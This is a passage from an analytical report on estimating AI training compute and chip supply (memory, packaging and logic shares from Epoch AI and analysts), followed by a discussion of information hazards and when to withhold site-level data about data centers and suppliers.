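The AI Office could use these figures to run the same check as for DeepSeek-V3. The form covers total parameters, which would be misleading for a mixture-of-experts model, but the AI Office could estimate active parameters by dividing the reported compute by six times the number of tokens. With V3's figures rounded as the form allows, this gives the correct number, 37 billion.

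The form has no column for the public. The AI Office and national authorities get the information only on request and must keep it confidential. Companies that build on a model get their part without asking, but it gives the model's size only as a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters, which isn't enough to calculate training compute.

Free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk don't need this documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so an open model like V3 could be exempt. Providers that don't sign the code have to show in other ways that they comply with the law. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, but models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These should include o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

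### One training run and the rest of the fleet

Even an exact figure for training compute is a poor guide to how much computing power a company has, because the final training run may account for only a small share of its compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including both experiments and final training runs. A $200 million run would be 4% of that, and a $500 million run 10%. The $5 billion is uncertain because Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spreads part of the cost over two years. Spreading it over four would raise the total to $7 billion and make the final run a smaller share.

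Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. The number of chips OpenAI had leads to a similar conclusion. By the power-based estimate described earlier, OpenAI had about 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024, enough to supply 100 million H100-hours in 11 days.

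A smaller final training run can therefore coincide with a larger research budget. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because it expected OpenAI's research spending to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. This evidence is fairly weak, since the spending covers the whole company and nobody outside OpenAI can assign it to particular models. The increase would also be much smaller if the 2024 figure was actually $7 billion.

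A developer's total number of chips is equally unhelpful for estimating the compute used to train one model. Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's chips combine those used for research, training and inference. The academic census of supercomputers lists machines but not how long a company used them for a particular model.

Serving users can also take more computation than training did. Inference needs only the first two of the six operations per parameter and token used in training, so matching the arithmetic of pre-training takes three times as many tokens, or 44 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. Processing that many would probably take more chip-hours than training did, because inference is often limited by memory and leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

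## Combining the sources into one model

Each source so far covers one stage of supply, so anyone who wants to know what limits AI chip production has to join several of them. Epoch AI does this for the three main components of a chip. Its components model starts from the number of chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon made, works out how much logic, packaging and memory those chips needed, and compares the result with the world's supply:

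share of supply used = (chips × amount per chip ÷ yield) ÷ total supply

The chip counts come from the sales estimates, and the supply totals come from TSMC's revenue, analysts' packaging figures and the memory makers' statements. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that the model also provides a check on the chip counts. If the chips would have needed more memory than the world made, at least one of the figures is wrong.

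### From chips sold to parts used

Epoch AI's 10-week lag applies only to logic wafers. For packaging and memory, Epoch AI assumes 8 weeks between the start of packaging and the chip's sale, so it assigns about two-thirds of the packaging and memory for chips sold in a quarter to the previous quarter. The table applies this rule to Amazon's Trainium2.

| Quarter of 2025 | Chips sold | Chips that used packaging and memory |
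|---|---|---|
| First | 210,000 | 237,000 |
| Second | 250,000 | 277,000 |
| Third | 290,000 | 320,000 |
| Fourth | 335,000 | 372,000 |
| Year | 1,085,000 | 1,205,000 |

The yearly totals differ by 11% because many of the chips sold in early 2026 used parts from 2025. Epoch AI had no sales figure for early 2026, so it projected sales of 390,000 chips from the trend, give or take 30%. The fourth-quarter estimate depends partly on this projection, and a 30% error in the projection would change the estimate by 21%.

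Unsold chips use up parts but don't appear in sales figures. Nvidia's balance sheet for January 2026 listed $21.4 billion of inventory, including $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished products. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips account for 70% to 80% of this inventory, then divides by the production cost per chip. The 700,000 unsold H200s that Reuters reported would account for about $2.4 billion at a production cost of $3,480 each, which fits within the $8.8 billion of finished products.

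Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold those companies' unsold chips, so Epoch AI can't make the same adjustment for them. It probably underestimates how much memory Google and Amazon used.

### Packaging first, then memory

The 2025 results show two nearly exhausted inputs and one with plenty of other buyers.

| Input | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | All four designers, 2025 |
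|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 45.6% | 69.3% | About 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | About 87% |
| Advanced logic | 5.4% | 7.4% | About 10% |

Nvidia's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose so fast largely because its newer chips use much more of it. An H100 has 80 GB and a B300 has 288 GB. The company's HBM use nearly tripled to $24.3 billion, while the world market doubled.

The four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity in the two quarters to March 2025, and 84% by the end of the year. According to de Vries, TSMC's chairman said in September 2023 that the shortage would last another year and a half, which would put its end at about March 2025. The match with the date implied by Epoch AI's figures is encouraging, although that date depends on the assumption that capacity grew in a straight line.

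For HBM, the four designers' share reached 97% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Part of that is memory Nvidia had bought but not yet used. Epoch AI's median assumptions are that half of the AI-related raw materials were HBM and that Nvidia acquired 70% of this stock in the fourth quarter:

$3.8 billion × 75% × 50% × 70% = $1.0 billion

The stockpiled memory equals 9% of the quarter's supply, or between 5% and 13% across Epoch AI's ranges. Without it, the designers' share would have been about 88% instead of 97%. Some of the 97% may therefore not have gone into chips that quarter, though stockpiling still takes memory away from other buyers.

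A better test of the model comes from the HBM that it couldn't assign to any of the four designers, which was worth about $2.65 billion, or 36% of the supply, in the fourth quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis separately estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December, just before American export controls took effect. If each stack held 16 GB at $12 to $15 per GB, those shipments were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or half to almost two-thirds of the unassigned HBM. The unassigned share fell to 15% in the following quarter. Epoch AI hadn't used the December shipments to calculate the unassigned amount, so the match is more convincing than agreement with a total that it had used to adjust the model.

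### Why the logic share is 10%, 11% or 12%

Epoch AI has published three figures for the designers' share of advanced logic: 12% in an analysis published on 12 March 2026, 11% in the May announcement of its data explorer, and 10% in its methodology. Its components changelog lists only the initial release and gives no reason for the change, but the published inputs account for most of it.

In the March analysis, Epoch AI assumed a lag of 16 weeks for logic instead of 10. It compared the chips of 2025 with wafers made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, which it approximated as a third of 2024's output plus two-thirds of 2025's. The methodology's quarterly figures add up to 2.50 million wafers for 2024 and 3.83 million for 2025, so the total for that period is

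2.50 million ÷ 3 + 3.83 million × 2 ÷ 3 = 3.39 million wafers

A 12% share of this is 406,000 wafers. The same 406,000 would be only 10.6% of calendar 2025's output, which the newer model uses.

The rest could come from Trainium2. Epoch AI cut its 2025 estimate for that chip by about 900,000 on 23 March. If a wafer yields 30 to 40 working Trainium2s, the cut lowers the logic share by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, to about 10%. Epoch AI also changed how it treats inventory, but that change had little net effect if this reconstruction is right.

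The 11% probably reflects another lag, the 12 weeks that Epoch AI's FAQ gives for logic. For Trainium2, the two extra weeks raise the number of wafers used in 2025 by about 2%. Epoch AI's estimate of logic spending implies a share between 9.6% and 10.4%. If the unrounded share is near the top of that range, a 2% increase would be enough for it to round to 11%. Epoch AI's May announcement applies the 11% to both 2024 and 2025, which looks like a mistake because the methodology gives 7.1% for 2024.

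This means the change from 12% to 10% between two Epoch AI pages isn't evidence that AI's use of logic fell. It doesn't affect the finding that logic was the least scarce of the three inputs.

### What limited the B300

To apply the scarcest-input rule to real numbers, suppose that Nvidia's B300 had been the only AI chip in production in the fourth quarter of 2025.

| Input | Supply in the quarter | One B300 needs | B300s this allows |
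|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $11.2 billion | 288 GB at $15 per GB, or $4,320 | 2.6 million |
| CoWoS | 198,000 wafers | 1/16 of a wafer | 3.2 million |
| Logic | 576,000 TSMC wafers at 5 nm and 4 nm | 2 dies, at 37 good dies per wafer | 10.7 million |

The memory price is Epoch AI's central value for the B200, the B300's predecessor. The logic limit also comes from Epoch AI's figures for the B200, whose dies are about 800 mm² each and have a central yield of 60%. About 62 such dies fit on a wafer, and about 37 of them work.

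The CoWoS limit depends on how many interposers fit on a wafer. Two 800 mm² dies and eight 11 mm × 11 mm memory stacks cover 2,568 mm². With small gaps, they need an interposer about 53 to 55 mm on a side, and 15 to 17 of those fit on a wafer.

These limits ignore packaging failures. If one package in ten failed, each limit would fall by 10%, and memory would allow 2.3 million chips.

Memory was therefore probably the scarcest input, but packaging was nearly as scarce. At a memory price of $14 per GB, the memory limit rises to 2.8 million. If CoWoS capacity was at the bottom of the analysts' range and only 15 packages fit on a wafer, the packaging limit also falls to 2.8 million. No plausible change to these assumptions would make logic the scarcest of the three, provided that Nvidia could buy the wafers. Using all the memory would have required 24% of TSMC's output at these nodes, most of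 which normally goes to other customers.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) uses the same rule to estimate how much computing power American buyers would lose to exports to China. An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight of the same type. If memory is the limit and its supply can't grow, every 100,000 H200s made for China displace 75,000 B200s, which would have had 1.7 times as much computing power as the H200s. The ratio would change if packaging were the limit, because an H200 package is smaller than a B200 package.

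The scarcest input may have changed in 2026, but as of late November, Epoch AI's data still ended with 2025. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would take about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, while Live in the Future cites a TrendForce figure of 36%. At 60%, AI chip designers would have much less room to outbid phone makers for wafers than at 36%. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, a commercial product that covers the same supply chain, still describes HBM as the main limit for most AI chips.

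A model can also miss a shortage of an input it leaves out. LongPort's *Morgan Stanley*, a summary of a bank's research note, lists ABF substrates, the boards that sit under the finished package, as a constraint alongside HBM. Epoch AI includes substrates only as part of a fixed cost per chip, so its model would not show a substrate shortage.

### How errors combine

Suppose that an estimate multiplies three factors and each could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. If the errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, the combined uncertainty is

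combined factor = 1.4^√(3 + 6ρ)

The table applies this to an estimate of 2 million chips.

| Correlation between errors | Combined factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.8 | 1.1–3.6 million |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.9–4.6 million |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 2.7 | 0.7–5.5 million |

When a model multiplies several estimates, their errors partly cancel if they are independent but compound in full if they are fully correlated. Correlation can help when the model divides one estimate by another, because an error they share drops out.

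In the March analysis, Epoch AI drew each uncertain input independently in its simulations, which corresponds to the top row. Its work on component costs shows how much wider the range could be. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component spending in the fourth quarter of 2025, with a range of 60% to 67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain. The range widens to 54% to 73% if the other costs are all wrong in the opposite direction to memory. This is a worst case, since four prices are unlikely to reach their extremes together.

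Chains of assumed market shares are especially risky. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) starts with 3.5 million Blackwell chips, assumes that they are 75% of Nvidia's capacity and that Nvidia has 80% of the world's, and estimates the world total at about 5 million Blackwell equivalents. Dividing 3.5 million by both shares gives 5.8 million. Epoch AI's totals put Nvidia's share of cumulative computing power nearer 65%, which would raise the result to 7.2 million.

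Physical limits can narrow such ranges. The four designers' HBM use for 2025 exceeds the world's supply in about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations, and their CoWoS use exceeds supply in almost none. A modeller could discard these impossible combinations.

The same check might have exposed the Trainium2 mistake. Epoch AI's figures for the other three companies leave about 48,000 CoWoS wafers for Amazon in 2025, or one wafer for every 25 chips. At that rate, the 900,000 chips that Epoch AI later removed would have needed another 36,000 wafers. That would have raised the designers' share for the year from 87% to about 93%, which is still possible. But if those chips were spread evenly over the year, the share for the first quarter would have risen from 99% to about 106%. This would have been a useful warning, though not proof, because the quarterly supply is interpolated.

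### Different publications, same analysts

Two of the five firms that Epoch AI names as independent checks on its results, SemiWiki and TrendForce, also supplied its CoWoS capacity figures. SemiWiki and Epoch AI both put Google's share of CoWoS demand at 13%, but this agreement can't confirm the total from which that share is calculated.

JPMorgan's estimates for Google are more informative because they differ from Epoch AI's. The bank estimated 70,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, 37% and 19% more than Epoch AI. It lists these wafers under Broadcom, so they may include chips for other Broadcom customers, such as Meta.

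Analysts often agree on shares while disagreeing on totals. Morgan Stanley projected that Nvidia would use 77% of the wafers for AI processors in 2025 (Shilov, *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*), and Epoch AI's figures imply a similar 74%. But Morgan Stanley expected the B200 alone to need 220,000 logic wafers, while Epoch AI's total for all Nvidia AI chips is about 283,000. Packaging forecasts for 2026 show the same pattern. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 CoWoS wafers, about 60% of world demand, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). By March 2026, IFP reported that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000, which was still more than half of TSMC's expected output.

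Academic and policy papers also use the same few estimates. de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, estimates AI's electricity use from TSMC's CoWoS capacity, citing a "broad analyst consensus" on that figure. A separate paper on supply-chain concentration, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), takes its packaging share from TrendForce and its memory shares from Counterpoint, which is also Epoch AI's source for HBM shares. IFP and CNAS (2026) both use Epoch AI's data to analyse H200 exports.

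Calculations that look unrelated can share an error. If analysts' estimate of CoWoS capacity is 20% too low, for example, Epoch AI will overstate the designers' share and de Vries-Gao will understate electricity use. Anyone combining sources should therefore trace each number to its origin and count each origin once, so that ten articles citing SemiWiki's capacity figure count as one piece of evidence.

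### Checks from outside the chip industry

Electricity totals can reveal only a very large error in the chip count. The average running stock during 2025 was probably about 10 million H100e. At about 1.3 kW of site capacity per H100e and 70% average use, those chips would have drawn about 9 GW, a plausible 17% of the 55 GW that the International Energy Agency estimates for all data centers. Adding 4 million H100e would raise AI's draw by less than 4 GW, or 7% of the agency's total, which is too small a difference to show whether 12 million or 16 million were running at the end of the year. A stock four times as large, however, would be hard to reconcile with that total.

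Data center capacity gives a somewhat sharper comparison. If sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, 30 to 39 million H100e were running in late November 2026, depending on how long installation takes. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, they would need 30 to 39 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's map listed 15.1 GW, so half to three-fifths of the power would have to be at data centers it doesn't list. That fits the map's focus on large, recent sites, but nobody has located the other 15 to 24 GW. A much lower chip total would also fit the map.

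Known sites are better at setting a minimum, because a sales estimate below the capacity of confirmed, operating sites would have to be wrong.

Newer disclosures can also correct the totals that older studies assumed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumed that Nvidia had made about 4.5 million H100s by the end of 2024 to estimate how many its census had missed. Nvidia later said that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, including H200s, outside China through October 2025. The assumed total was therefore probably too high, which would mean that the census covered a larger share of H100s than the paper calculated.

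### Grading the sources

The table grades each kind of source. Under "Tested error" it gives the best available comparison, even where no true value exists.

| Source | Directness | Accountability | Tested error | Delay | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC revenue by node | Exact dollars, inferred wafers | Company is liable | 4–13% above SemiAnalysis; no true count | Weeks | Past logic output |
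| Factory databases | Capacity, not output | Little | Unknown | Months to years | Finding planned fabs |
| Analysts' CoWoS figures | Estimated capacity | Reputation only | Forecasts for 2026 varied twofold; no true value | Days to weeks | Spotting shortages |
| Memory makers' statements | Dollars, not stacks | Liable for own revenue, not market totals | Market total untested | Weeks | Yearly HBM supply |
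| Chip sales from accounts | Revenue divided by assumed prices | Liable for revenue only | Hopper 7.5% too high, Blackwell 15% too low | One to two months | World chip total |
| Hyperscaler filings | Spending by the whole company | Audited each year | Plausible for Meta, about half the expected power for Google | Weeks | Limits on purchases |
| Satellite images and permits | Cooling and power equipment | Permit applicants answer to regulators | 80% within a factor of 1.4, by Epoch AI's own judgement | Days to months | Size and timing of large sites |
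| Grid connection requests | Plans, not demand | Weak, because filing is cheap | No measured completion rate | Years ahead | Upper limit on planned load |
| Grid load forecasts | Expected demand | Planners publish comparisons with actual demand | 8% too low in four PJM areas, half a year ahead | Months to years ahead | Power needs in the next year |
| Electricity statistics | Modelled from equipment | Agency reputation | Rough match with PJM's meters | About a year | Catching very large errors |
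| Customs and smuggling records | Declared value, rarely chip type | Exporters are liable for declarations | Unknown; smuggling range is more than fivefold | Months | Trade routes and minimum flows |
| Model documentation | Stated or calculated operations | Weak outside the EU | DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other; no outside check | At release, or never | Compute for one training run |

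## When detail should be withheld

A model that shows which input to AI chip production is scarcest also shows which input's loss would do the most damage. Forecasters can use it to predict output, and governments can use it to decide what to stockpile. But a saboteur could also use it to choose a target, and a company could use it to find where a rival's supply is vulnerable.

World totals would do little to help someone disrupt the supply of computing power. The difficult cases involve operational detail, meaning information that would help someone disrupt a particular site or supplier. A dependency model can produce such detail even when all its inputs are public, because it combines scattered facts into a ranking of the most important sites and suppliers.

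### Attackers, defenders and everyone else

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this kind of problem an information hazard, which he defines as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His types include the data hazard, where specific facts such as a weapon's blueprint are dangerous, and the attention hazard, where the danger comes from drawing attention to facts that are already public. Adversaries have to search through countless ways to do harm to find a good one, so a published shortlist saves them much of the work.

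A ranking of suppliers by how hard they are to replace can help an attacker even if every fact behind it is already public. Suppose a supply chain has 200 suppliers, four of which would be very hard to replace. An attacker who picked five suppliers at random would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of those four. With a published ranking, the chance would be 100%. Real attackers wouldn't choose at random, so the ranking would help them less than this example suggests.

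Bostrom doesn't try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms. He also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by his account, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A blank in an otherwise complete table of suppliers could attract similar curiosity.

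The legal scholar Peter Swire offers a more practical test. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he argues that the case for disclosure depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Depending on the answers, either the computer security experts' saying that there is no security through obscurity or the military saying that loose lips sink ships can be right. This gives four cases, which the table illustrates with examples from AI computing.

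| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Much help to defenders | Open source: general advice on keeping backups in several regions | Information sharing: a warning that many companies depend on the same few suppliers |
| Little help to defenders | Public domain: the location of a huge, visible data center | Military: the layout of a site's power and security systems |

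The owner of a data center already knows its layout, so publishing it would mainly help outsiders. A shared supplier is a harder case, because the companies that depend on it may not know they share it. They also have no common chain of command, and nobody can warn them all without also alerting attackers. Swire expects disclosure to help defenders most under these conditions.

Swire also explains why secrecy works better for physical sites than for software. A hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times with little effort and learn from each attempt, while someone attacking a military base may get only one try. Data centers fall in between. Satellites pass over them repeatedly, so anyone can keep studying the outside, but few people ever see the inside. Secrecy can therefore protect the interior much better than the location.

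*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, praised the paper but called its model only "semi-mathematical" because it ranks effects as high or low without attaching numbers. A bigger gap for AI computing is that the matrix doesn't count what grid planners, forecasters and people who live next to a data center gain from a disclosure, since they are neither attackers nor defenders.

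### What RAND found in public maps

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some US agencies took maps and other geographic data offline. Two federal mapping agencies then asked RAND, an American research organisation, how much such data would help an attacker. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) reports that the RAND team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs, offices and initiatives that published geographic information. From these, the team selected the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. It also examined over 300 non-federal sources to see whether an attacker could get the same facts there.

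Fewer than 6% of the 629 datasets (at most 37) looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1% (at most six) looked both useful and hard to replace with another source, and agencies had already withdrawn those. The study found no dataset that was essential to an attacker.

The researchers picked datasets that looked sensitive, so the share among all federal datasets was probably even lower. But "useful" was their own judgement, based on a series of imagined attacks.

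The difference between choosing a target and planning an attack helps explain the low numbers. Public information is plentiful for choosing a target, but planning an attack takes current detail about a site's interior, weaknesses and guards, which RAND found to be scarce in public sources. Attackers are more likely to get that detail by watching the site, reading engineering textbooks or talking to people who know that kind of facility.

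Attackers who lack information about one site can choose another or use a cruder weapon. In one simulation, making the target's coordinates less accurate barely reduced the chance of destroying it. RAND concluded that withholding information can support physical protection but probably won't achieve much alone.

This is good evidence for publishing the location and approximate size of large data centers, but much weaker evidence for publishing a dependency model. RAND left out new information that someone might create by combining sources, as a dependency model does, although it acknowledged that an attacker could gain from it. It also made an exception for weak points that aren't obvious, such as a choke point in a power grid.

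The argument that attackers can switch targets may not apply here either. Someone trying to slow AI chip production has far fewer good targets than the thousands available to someone trying to frighten the public. Hiding which suppliers are hardest to replace might therefore achieve more than hiding details of one bridge among many.

The study is also more than 20 years old, and compiling public facts has become much easier. An attacker could use a language model to gather them, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* did. The risk from compilation is therefore greater than it was in 2004, but withholding a compilation also protects less than it did then.

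### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Banking apps and company services in the region went down. More than six months later, one facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report republished in Hindustan Times. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon had given up on recovering some of the data.

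Amazon doesn't usually disclose exactly how many data centers it has, but drones still hit three of them. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such facilities are hard to hide. AI data centers tend to be larger than these cloud facilities, so they should be even harder to hide.

The changes after the strikes mostly concerned where computing happens and how to protect it. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and the Emirates, which normally keep companies' data in the country, let some organisations move it abroad. Officials suggested building data centres underground or placing drone defences near them. OpenAI was supposed to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but still hadn't signed a lease, although Hindustan Times doesn't establish that the war was the reason.

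The war also reduced the supply of satellite images. In early March, the American company Planet Labs began holding back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for four days. It soon extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet said this was its own decision. In April, it agreed to a US government request to withhold the images indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March.

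Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but the dispute resumed in the autumn. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cited a New York Times report of new government pressure on satellite companies. At the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were again withholding images at Washington's request.

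A two-week delay in publishing satellite images can protect soldiers, who may have moved by then, but it does almost nothing to protect a data center, which stays in place. The delay barely affects researchers tracking construction, because the dates in their timelines can already be off by months. An indefinite ban is much worse for them. From March until at least the spring, an analyst couldn't have used new Planet images to follow a construction site in the Gulf, though Planet's decision didn't cover the free European images that show the main stages of construction.

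Interests other than security were also at stake. American officials and members of Congress worry that Iran uses commercial images to aim at US military sites, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). This concern is serious, but CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) reports that satellite images had also helped journalists investigate a strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the war, which a preliminary assessment attributed to the United States. The US government, which later asked for the images to stay private, therefore had something to lose from their publication. It is also one of Planet's largest customers. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit, argued in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the ban seemed to affect the American public's understanding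 more than the battlefield.

Vantor, Planet's main competitor, chose a narrower policy. For some areas, it limited who could order new images or buy old ones, but it kept supplying journalists with images of Iran and other parts of the region without delay. It had never given news outlets images of American or allied forces.

### Security secrets and business secrets

Bostrom distinguishes the risk that information strengthens an enemy from the risk that it strengthens a competitor. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, also treats the security and competitive motives for secrecy separately. The distinction is useful for AI computing data because much of what is missing seems to be withheld for business reasons.

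The OECD combines its factory data into totals by economy to keep the cooperation of its data suppliers. This is a good reason for the OECD to withhold detail, but it is not evidence that disclosing a factory's capacity would be dangerous.

EU rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy and water use to a European database. The EU publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. A site's yearly water use would be of little help to an attacker, but it could help a competitor work out the owner's costs or help residents object to the site.

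The rules of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity transmission between states, are more clearly about security. They restrict engineering details and vulnerability assessments that would be useful for planning an attack on energy infrastructure, but not information that only gives a facility's general location. This is close to RAND's distinction between planning an attack and choosing a target. People with a legitimate need can apply for access to the restricted information and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

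Data center developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project, so residents may not learn which company is behind it until late in the process. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from getting Google's water use figures, arguing that they were a trade secret. The city released them the following year. Google's data centers there were already well known, so keeping the figures secret did not hide the sites from potential attackers.

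One way to tell the two kinds of secrecy apart is to ask whom a restriction keeps out. According to the Federation of American Scientists, SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to companies for purposes such as forecasting and business intelligence. A subscription fee keeps out students and local newspapers, but a hostile government could easily pay it or buy through a front company. The commission's screening is imperfect too, but the commission at least asks applicants who they are and why they want the information.

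Some restrictions protect both commercial interests and security. PJM, for example, withheld the actual peak demand of large users in the Baltimore area because all of it came from a single customer. That protects the customer's business and might also make an attack slightly harder to plan. But if an agency cites security for withholding a figure that the owner's salespeople quote to clients, its real reason is probably commercial.

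### What the public gets from site-level data

Epoch AI publishes the name, satellite images, estimated power, cost and construction timeline of each large data center it tracks. It says the data is meant for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that insiders have a lot of proprietary data while many other people have none. On this view, keeping Epoch AI's data private would deprive outsiders of information that AI companies and their investors already have.

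Residents can use such data to check whether a company is keeping to its permits. National totals, for instance, would not have revealed the extra gas turbines at Colossus 1. Independent evidence also helps when a company's first account is incomplete. Amazon initially described the March strikes as a localized power issue, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*, though it may not have known more at that point.

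The Federation of American Scientists also suggests satellite images as one way to verify future agreements on AI. If two governments agreed to limit their largest data centers, each could use the images to look for undeclared construction in the other's territory. They wouldn't need a public map for this, because they could exchange lists of sites in confidence. Without a public map, though, smaller countries and the public would have to trust the two governments' claims that they were keeping to the limits.

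Dallas Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, opposes severe legal limits on speech but wants scientists, journalists and the general public to hold back voluntarily in especially sensitive areas. He also asks governments and journalists not to draw attention to sensitive facts, the risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A researcher can follow this advice and still publish nearly everything in a compute dataset, leaving out mainly a list of the named places whose loss would do the most damage.

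The opposite danger is that researchers and officials get used to withholding information. Bostrom notes that secrecy has often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power depends on access to secrets. Anyone who wants to withhold a figure should therefore have to explain what harm they expect from publishing it.

### Five questions before publishing

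RAND suggested that officials ask whether information is useful to an attacker, whether it is available elsewhere, and whether the security gained by restricting it outweighs the loss to society. Five questions about availability, granularity, delay, replacement and benefit can make these tests more specific for AI computing data. The table applies the five questions to three generic items.

| Question | A country's total AI computing power | Location and approximate power of a large data center | Named factories, ranked by how hard they are to replace |
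|---|---|---|---|
| Can people get it elsewhere? | Yes, as rival estimates | Usually, from permits, news and images | Many of the facts, but rarely the ranking |
| How detailed is it? | One number for many sites | One site, without its interior | Individual factories |
| Would a delay reduce the risk? | There is little risk to reduce | Hardly, because the building stays put | Only if the factories become easier to replace |
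| How quickly could the owner replace what was lost? | Not applicable | Months or longer | Very slowly, by definition |
| Who benefits from publication? | Forecasters and officials | Residents, grid planners and researchers | Mainly governments and large buyers |
| Decision | Publish | Publish, without layouts or security details | Publish totals and keep the named list private |

The data center is the hardest case, because a strike on it could do lasting damage. But withholding its location would achieve little if anyone can see the building from the road, and the people who live nearby have a strong claim to know what it is. Withholding a diagram of its electrical system would be justified, because the diagram is hard to get elsewhere and useful for planning an attack, and few readers need it.

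Delaying publication works best for facts that soon stop being true. RAND gives the example of a backup system that is down today. An analyst could report the outage after the repair, when the information would still help people study reliability but would no longer help an attacker. The same applies to a security flaw that the owner can fix.

For the ranked list, a forecaster usually needs only a few numbers and no names. Take an invented part for AI chips. The largest factory makes 40% of the supply, customers together hold enough stock for eight weeks, and replacing the factory would take a year. If the factory closed, the lost output would be

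0.40 × 52 weeks = 20.8 weeks of world supply

The stock would cover eight of those weeks, leaving a shortfall of 12.8 weeks, or about a quarter of a year's supply. This calculation does not require the factory's name or address.

Leaving out names doesn't always hide the factory. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so anyone in the industry would know which one "the largest supplier" meant. In a market like this, the author can give a wide range for the replacement time, or report one figure for several kinds of parts. Some risk will remain, and the author has to weigh it against what readers learn.

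Readers can also recover a missing number by subtraction. If a table gives a total of 100,000 units for five factories and lists figures for four of them that add up to 85,000, the fifth must make 15,000. To prevent this, the author would have to remove a second factory's figure or the total.

It is safer to decide before collecting the data which categories to withhold. If the rule is to omit replacement times for all factories, the omission doesn't single out any one of them. The rule should also include a review date. Once a company has published the information in its annual report, for example, withholding it only makes it harder for readers to find.
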